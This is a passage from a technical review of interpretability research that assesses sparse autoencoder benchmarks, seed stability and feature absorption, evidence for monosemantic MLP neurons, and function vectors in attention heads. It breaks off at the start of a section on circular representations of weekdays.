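|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model, given an automatically generated description of a latent, can predict which texts activate it. The probing score is how accurately the single best latent detects a concept, such as sentiment or a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test copies some latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

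According to the paper's summary, the baselines "match" ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the ordinary SAE on all three measures. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. The interpretability score also appears to come from the soft-frozen decoder, though the main text gives it as 0.88.

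Probing uses the latents' values, which the encoder computes. The frozen-decoder baseline trains its encoder normally, so its probing score also doesn't measure how well random directions do. The frozen-encoder baseline is a better control for probing, and it scored 0.64. This is still well above chance, probably because the best of 73,728 random directions will often correlate with a concept.

For editing, training can still change the soft-frozen decoder's directions substantially, despite its name. Let s be a direction's random starting point and t any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction 0.8s + 0.6t also has length 1 and has a cosine of 0.8 with s, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with t is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02, so training can make a direction that was nearly unrelated to a target strongly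 related to it.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the starting points. That rules out learning the feature's exact direction, but not learning a direction that partly points towards it. They also tried tighter constraints. The next table adds the highest cosine that each constraint allows with a target at right angles to the starting point:

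| Minimum cosine with random start | Highest cosine with target | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SAE) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The last row uses uniformly random directions, like the starting points in the soft-frozen rows. The frozen decoder in the first table instead uses random directions that vary in the same way as real activations. That raises its explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 but makes little difference to the other two scores. The editing score falls only slightly under the tighter constraints, as the paper emphasises, but it falls sharply once the directions cannot move at all. This suggests that the small movements account for much of the editing score.

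The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 because it leaves every other fact unchanged, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to the score for doing nothing. The test hardly distinguishes a good SAE from a useless one at a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, where every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including a frozen one that explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing.

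Statistical tests in the paper's appendix also contradict the word "match". With three runs of each, ordinary SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than frozen baselines in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, the differences are small enough to support the paper's main conclusion that a good score on these benchmarks doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a verdict against SAEs.

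*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply, though Chanin describes it as complementary. Chanin reran the benchmarks on a fixed SAE from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. On the probing test, two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the 0.03 between the ordinary SAE and the frozen decoder. A newer version, with 113 datasets instead of 5, could detect differences of 0.004. Another benchmark, which measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on artificial data. Because the benchmarks are this weak, similar scores for the ordinary SAE and the frozen decoder are not good evidence that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

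### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model, whereas Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A randomised model has learned nothing about language, yet in many settings the SAE latents received interpretability scores similar to those from the trained model. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

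In a control experiment, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. Layers with random weights evidently preserve information about the current token, and an SAE can recover it. A latent that responds only to the word "bridge" is easy to describe, even if the network does nothing with it.

In the trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas most latents in the random models responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion, reports that several interpretability researchers consider the results valid but partly due to the automatic labelling method. The experiment shows that a clear label and accurate readings can come from the text alone, so they don't establish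 that the model computes or uses the concept. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

### Splitting and absorption

A latent's label can also suggest that it covers more cases than it does. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, which is never in doubt. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm as long as a researcher finds both latents.

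Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, but it didn't activate on "short". A second latent, which responded to forms of "short", activated instead. The second latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the first latent does when active. Ablating the second latent reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from the latent before ablating it.

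This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. If "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and the rest of the meaning of "short" is (0, 1), the activation for "short" is (1, 1). With one latent for each direction, the SAE activates both at a strength of 1, for a total of 2. With a combined latent, (0.71, 0.71), it activates only that latent, at a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the SAE learns the combined latent and leaves the "starts with S" latent inactive for "short".

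Chanin and colleagues showed the same thing in an artificial network with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", absorption appeared. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested on language models, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

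The first-letter probes outperformed the SAE latents, so the model has usable directions for first letters, but the SAE represents them with arbitrary gaps. Someone using a latent to monitor deception would have no obvious way to tell which kinds of deception other latents had absorbed.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs recovered a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. The paper counted a latent as shared if its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder direction. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42%.

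Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no close counterpart. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in no other. Overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries and for the older ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

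In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using different seeds, to study the latents that don't reappear. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Their matching standard is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only decoder directions, and the two studies also used different models. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

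Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to spelling, punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

The unstable latents also lay in roughly the same part of the activation space in every SAE, even though the individual directions differed. For example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might learn (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). The directions within each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same three dimensions. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so comparing individual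 latents would show no overlap.

When SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different directions, they may have found the same structure but divided it differently. In that case, which directions an SAE learns depends partly on the random seed, and a label for one of them describes the SAE as much as the model. Checking whether a direction recurs across seeds is a useful filter, but it doesn't prove that the direction is a real feature, since the same bias, such as absorption, could appear in every run.

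### Whether features have to form one dictionary

There may also be no single correct dictionary for an SAE to find. Bushnaq imagines a model with directions for 1,000 animals, all within a space of 50 dimensions that stand for attributes such as size and furriness. The elephant direction is a particular mixture of these attributes. Some later parts of the model use the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Others use the furriness direction to predict whether a person with allergies will have problems.

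Suppose "large" is (1, 0), "grey" is (0, 1) and "elephant" is (0.71, 0.71). An activation of (0.71, 0.71) equals one unit of "elephant", or 0.71 units each of "large" and "grey". Adding all three at those strengths would give (1.41, 1.41), which is twice the activation. If an SAE uses the animals, it is easy to understand how the model looks up facts about them, but anything that depends on size seems to depend on hundreds of animals. If it uses the attributes instead, the effects of size are easy to understand, but looking up facts about an animal seems to depend on a combination of attributes.

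In a reply to the post, another researcher argued that the attributes are the real features in this example and the animals are only common combinations of them, since the model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq answered that the elephant direction is still special because parts of the model respond specifically to it. They disagree about what counts as a feature. If a feature is whatever later layers read, there may be no dictionary that gives every feature the right strength, even if the model represents each one as a direction. Bushnaq thinks this is common, but the example is invented, and it is unclear how often real models work this way.

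### Controlling false discoveries

A large dictionary also makes it easy to find a latent that seems to match a concept by chance. If none of 32,768 latents were linked to sentiment and a researcher tested them all, about 1,600 would still appear linked at the usual 5% significance level.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method for this problem, called knockoffs, to an SAE for Pythia 70M. The method has four steps:

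1. It records the values of 512 of the most active latents on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.
2. For each latent, it creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the labels.
3. It trains a classifier for sentiment on the latents and the copies together, and subtracts the size of each copy's weight from that of its original.
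4. It selects latents whose difference exceeds a threshold. Because copies beat originals only by chance, the number that do so by the same margin gives an estimate of how many selected latents are false discoveries.

With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the method selected 129 latents. For 129 selections, the rule allows at most 11 copies to beat their originals by the threshold.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about the task and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because the method tests whether a latent helps to predict sentiment beyond what the other latents already provide. A latent that detects legal language perfectly would fail this test, and so might one of two latents that both detect praise. A latent that the method doesn't select may still be linked to sentiment.

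The limit on false discoveries is approximate, because the copies are generated as if latents followed a bell-shaped distribution, whereas most latents in an SAE are zero most of the time. The concept can be read from the selected latents, but the method does not test whether the model uses them. Even so, it addresses the risk of false discoveries, which researchers usually ignore when they search a dictionary for a latent that fits their concept.

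### What SAEs have been useful for

When researchers already know which concept they want, other methods usually do better than SAEs. In AxBench, SAEs were worse than the difference of means at detecting concepts and steering, although choosing latents by their effect on the output improved steering. Chanin describes work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. A team at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety-related task in 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority.

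SAEs have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know which concepts to look for, because a probe can find only the concept labeled in its training data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites two 2025 papers by Movva, Peng and colleagues on this use of SAEs. One uses SAEs to generate hypotheses, and the title of the other recommends using them "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts".

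An SAE can find a direction for a concept that a researcher might not have thought to train a probe for. One example is the "fake" and "fraud" direction from the J-lens experiments, which covers both April Fools' papers and staged emails.

Gaps and unstable directions matter less in this kind of work. If a latent misses some examples of a concept, a researcher can still notice the concept, collect a fuller set of examples and train a probe on them. The researcher can then ablate the probe's direction to test whether the model uses it.

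## MLP neurons and attention heads as carriers of concepts

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. But an SAE's directions depend partly on the SAE's design and random seed, whereas a neuron's direction is part of the model itself. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

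The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed to respond to stranger mixtures. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes two results from 2023 that made interpreting neurons look hopeless. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI to describe neurons automatically found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer language model on a rubric from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

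Other work from that time was more encouraging. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* trained probes to detect more than 100 features in seven models, limiting each probe to one or a few neurons. Many features in early layers needed a combination of neurons, but middle layers seemed to have single neurons dedicated to higher-level properties of the text. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists later discoveries, including neurons that regulate how confident a prediction is and families of neurons that recur in separately trained GPT-2 models.

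Most researchers nevertheless attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, although *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* had warned that this was only one possible explanation.

### Gated neurons and their poles

A neuron with a ReLU never has a negative activation. Newer models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 use gated neurons, which can have either sign. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, g and u, and combines them:

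a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation a is about 5.7. If u is −2 instead, a is −5.7. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and a is only about −0.3 even when u is 2.

A positive activation pushes the residual stream along the neuron's fixed output vector, and a negative one pushes it in the opposite direction. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and judges them separately.

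The two poles also respond to different inputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a strongly active pole responds to roughly one direction in the layer's input. This direction is the sum of the weights for g and u for the positive pole and their difference for the negative pole. The two directions are nearly at right angles, so a researcher who treats both poles as one unit may find two unrelated concepts in it, even though each pole represents only one.

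### The case for returning to neurons

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay in October 2026. It reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons have changed, because the two figures come from different models and tools. OpenAI's figure also came from a score for automatic descriptions, while Cammarata's estimate depends on judgements about what counts as one job.

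Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to neighbouring concepts during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is right, a neuron's meanings have a traceable connection, whereas superposition would put unrelated concepts together because they rarely interfere with each other. But someone who sees the neuron only after training could invent a connection between almost any two concepts, so the explanation is most convincing where researchers have followed the neuron through training.

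The essay also revisits evidence from vision models. In one circuit, an early example of superposition, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped find this circuit, now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. InceptionV1's last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret.

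Tigges, Kowal and colleagues provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP layers contain many small MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and one shared expert is always active.

For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. Most of the weak activations in those experts therefore matter little to predictions, even when all of them are removed together.

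To find out what the strong activations do, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones respond to it. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though some were polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. The team tested these descriptions in three ways:

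- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, though the comparison was with random text, which seldom resembles what a neuron detects.
- The judge also estimated the activation at each token. In passages with strong activations, these estimates recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- The descriptions helped to write new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

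The second test is the most informative about whether a model uses a direction, because it measures whether a description captures the part of a neuron's behaviour that affects the model's predictions. A description that only names a broad topic should do badly.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reached a related conclusion by tracing circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. It found that circuits built from neurons were as sparse as those built from SAE latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

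### What triggers a neuron and what it adds

Most descriptions of neurons come from the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows programme, instead looks at what neurons add to the residual stream.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two prompts, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John), and makes "John" more likely in both cases. It looks polysemantic if judged only by the topics of these prompts. An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

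Judging a neuron by the inputs that activate it and judging it by its output can give different results, because many inputs can produce a large activation a, but the neuron always adds the same vector w, scaled by a. If a is 2 and w is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the neuron adds (1.2, 1.6, 0), whatever the text is about. A fixed vector can still combine concepts. If "John" were the direction (1, 0, 0) and "Tuesday" were (0, 1, 0), this neuron would add both every time it fired.

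Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to interpret neurons' output vectors and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is a little surprising, because the logit lens works poorly on early layers.

The 1% figure concerns what a neuron adds, so it doesn't conflict with the many older examples of neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. It may also leave out some mixtures, because the lens works poorly for concepts that no single token names. A neuron with one clear output can still be a poor detector, because someone who saw only that the "John" neuron was active could not tell whether the text was about passwords or the Bible.

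Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing a large number of neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that context switches on and off. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which adds a steering vector v with strength ReLU(w · h + b), has the same form as an ordinary ReLU neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that steering with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So neurons seem better suited to steering than to detection.

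### Neurons compared with learned directions

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how much a learned dictionary adds to the neurons a model already has. They studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few latents at a time. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if both its encoder and decoder directions closely match those of one neuron.

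Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features accounted for roughly half of all latent activations in late layers. They also reappeared when training started from a different random seed. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons and so 20,480 poles, pairs of transcoders gave these results:

| Latents in each transcoder | Shared between two seeds | Shared and neuron features |
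|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A dictionary about 30 times larger had only slightly more than twice as many shared latents. In the largest transcoder, a little under half of the shared latents were neuron features, so the dictionary still had stable directions that no single neuron explains.

The researchers also compared how small changes in the input affect the output of the layer and of the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone. The remaining latents scored about 0.05.

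These results show that neurons are real units of an MLP layer's computation, but not that each neuron represents a single human concept. The first point is partly true by construction, because the layer's output is a sum of neuron contributions, and a network trained to imitate the layer can be expected to rediscover those neurons.

Some concepts seem to need more than one neuron. In a test of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent's strongest activation was on the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to 0% for the best neuron. Yet the neurons detected these phrases with an average AUROC of 0.988. A neuron can distinguish texts with a phrase from texts without it even though it activates most strongly on something else.

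In another example, Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activated, none of them dedicated to "red". The transcoder had clean "red" latents that each combined two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as single units.

### What counts as one job

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five standards researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning. The unit may respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, fit a short description, play one causal role, or be impossible to split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one standard and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron arguably plays one causal role, but the inputs it responds to are not about one subject.

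Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on such choices, including whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. Results can also depend on which text a tool examines. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool considered only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

The threshold for counting the neuron as active matters more. The Titanic neuron also activates, more weakly, on text about other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata regards these as related offshoots, but the label "Titanic" is still wrong for much of the text that activates the neuron. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the same problem.

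Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this effect by testing how easily a judge can tell one unit's activating examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the examples were each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from across the whole range of activations.

### How much the weak activations matter

Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations are a minor problem because they hardly affect the model's output. They report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, but their evidence on sparsity comes from one model.

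An account named inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole of each MLP layer. The study kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
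|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose, to 286,000 out of about 1.3 million in the largest model.

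These shares are well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, partly because they left the shared expert untouched. When the study counted that expert, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

The study also gives reason to doubt that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. Each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, and those tokens may already be similar to one another. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when tokens were grouped by similarity instead of by the router. The study did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

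The post's title claims more than its evidence supports. The study counted how many neurons a model needs, not how many concepts each neuron represents, and 286,000 neurons that each represent one concept would be consistent with Cammarata's claim. The account has announced a separate study of labels to test the 90% estimate. The counts do weaken the argument that weak activations can be ignored. If a dense model needs more than a fifth of its neurons on every token, descriptions of only the strongest few percent of activations leave out much of what affects its predictions.

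Another open question is whether the results hold for unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and proposes tests on gibberish, new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to bypass safety training. Interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly, and a neuron with a clear role in ordinary text may have a different role in those cases.

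### Superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that a well-trained transformer working near full capacity uses superposition to compress features in its residual stream, but not to store extra features in its MLP neurons.

Compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, and all 36,864 neurons add their outputs to a stream with only 768 dimensions. Even if every neuron represented exactly one concept, the stream would have 48 neuron directions per dimension, and at most 768 of the 36,864 directions could be perpendicular to one another.

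Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The earlier calculation for LLaMA-2 gave a noise level of about 0.16 on each reading when 100 other features were active. If each of the model's 32 layers added independent noise of that size and nothing removed it, the total would be about 0.9, nearly as large as the signal. A network could correct some of these errors, as the ReLU does in the pentagon example, but Linsefors thinks the drawbacks of doing so would probably outweigh the benefits.

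Her remaining evidence comes from a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons. This is weaker support because the method can miss components, just as SAEs miss features.

Linsefors's proposal would explain why neurons in late layers seem to represent single concepts while residual stream activations are hard to divide into features. It fits early layers less well, since *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported superposition there and Shabalin and Piotrowski found few neuron features, possibly because the neurons are more polysemantic. The two-word phrases are also a problem for the proposal if the model really represents them as combinations of neurons.

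How polysemantic neurons are may also depend on how a model is built. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that limits how many neurons can be active in each MLP layer. Its neurons were highly monosemantic, scoring 0.866 on an automated interpretability test. Compressing the network produced polysemantic neurons, as one would expect if limited capacity contributes to polysemanticity.

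### Directions in attention heads

Attention layers consist of several heads, which work in parallel. A neuron can only add multiples of one vector to the residual stream, but a head in Llama 3.1 8B can add any vector in a space of 128 dimensions. So a researcher who wants to link a head to a concept still has to find a direction within its output.

Heads and neurons can also represent a concept together. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found that some heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small in effect compute a linear summary of the surrounding text. Neurons in the same layer take this summary as input, and one of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

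In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, an early attempt to steer a model through its attention heads. They trained a probe for truth on each head's output, selected the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted only those heads' outputs along a truth direction as the model generated text.

Function vectors, from 2024, represent a task instead of a property such as truth. A model can infer a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot: cold, tall: short". Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, describe how Todd and colleagues turned this ability into a vector:

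1. They average each head's output over many prompts with ten examples of the task.
2. They give the model prompts with random word pairs, which don't reveal the task. They replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how far this restores the right answer.
3. They add together the average outputs of the heads that help most. The sum is the function vector.
4. They add this vector to the residual stream at one layer, for a prompt without examples. If the vector works, the model responds to "fast" with "slow".

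In GPT-J, one of the original models, results generally stopped improving after about ten heads, which suggested that a small group of heads carries information about the task.

### Function vectors in other models

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They built a vector for each model and task, then compared the model's accuracy using the vector with its accuracy when given five examples. They also tested task vectors, which copy the whole residual stream activation at one layer from a prompt with examples.

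| Method | Combinations reaching half of five-example accuracy | Combinations reaching 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The second row shows best-case results, with the best layer, strength and number of heads chosen for each combination of model and task. Even so, nearly half of the function vectors fell short of 90%.

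In some cases, a task also needed more than a few heads. On the capitals task in Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation from English into other languages needed more heads than translation into English. A sum over half of a model's heads can still be a useful steering vector, but it is not evidence that particular heads represent the task.

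### Function vectors with other prompts

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether a vector extracted from one wording of a task works with another. The study used 12 tasks, six models and eight templates per task, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". Each vector is the difference between the mean residual-stream activations on prompts with correct examples and on prompts with incorrect ones. The method can therefore show whether a task has a stable direction, but not which heads produce it.

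Where the vectors worked at all, they usually transferred well. These are the accuracies for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 74% | 74% |
| Plurals | 85% | 89% |
| Capitals | 67% | 63% |
| English to Spanish | 83% | 66% |

The vectors transferred no better between templates of similar style, such as two questions, than between templates of different styles. They therefore seem to capture something about the task beyond the wording of the prompt. But Nadaf excluded tasks with an accuracy of 10% or less on the original template, and success varied between models, as it did in the work of Da Silva and colleagues. Vectors for capitals reached 93% in base Gemma 2 9B but only 24% in base Mistral 7B.

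The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors was a poor predictor of transfer. It explained at most 1.1% of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task explained, and transfer failed for some pairs with a cosine above 0.8.

Nadaf's main claim is that function vectors can steer a model towards answers that cannot be decoded with the logit lens at any layer. For capitals in Llama, steering reached 88% accuracy with the best settings, but the correct answer was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time without steering and 7.8% with it.

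At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so a model that answers correctly 88% of the time should score well there. The gap between the steering and lens scores probably comes from how they were measured. A steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens score required the answer's first token to be among the top predictions for the next token. The gap is therefore weak evidence that steering works through directions the lens cannot detect.

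Nadaf also found that applying the output matrix to the function vectors gave mostly meaningless tokens, even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. The same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so we shouldn't expect it to point towards either word. The result fits Nadaf's interpretation that a function vector represents an operation for later layers to carry out. It also means that the words closest to a direction can be a poor guide to what the direction does.

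## Concepts that take more than one direction

"Two days later" is an operation, like the tasks in the function vector experiments. But if a model stores the days of the week in a circle, adding a vector cannot perform this operation.

### The days of the week as a circle

Suppose a model places day k at the angle 2πk/7, counting Monday as day 0. Its position is then (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), which puts neighbouring days about 51 degrees apart:

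| Day | k | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) |

"Two days later" adds 2 to k, which rotates every position by about 103 degrees. The matrix with rows (−0.22, −0.97) and (0.97, −0.22) performs this rotation, turning Monday into Wednesday and Friday into Sunday.

No single added vector can move both Monday to Wednesday and Friday to Sunday. The first move requires adding (−1.22, 0.97), and the second requires adding (1.52, −0.35), which points almost the opposite way. Adding the first vector to Friday gives (−2.12, 0.54), which is far outside the circle and closest to Thursday. Averaging the vectors for all seven starting days doesn't help either, because they add up to zero.

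Each day is still easy to detect with a linear probe. The projection on Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday perfectly from the rest.

### Finding circles in language models

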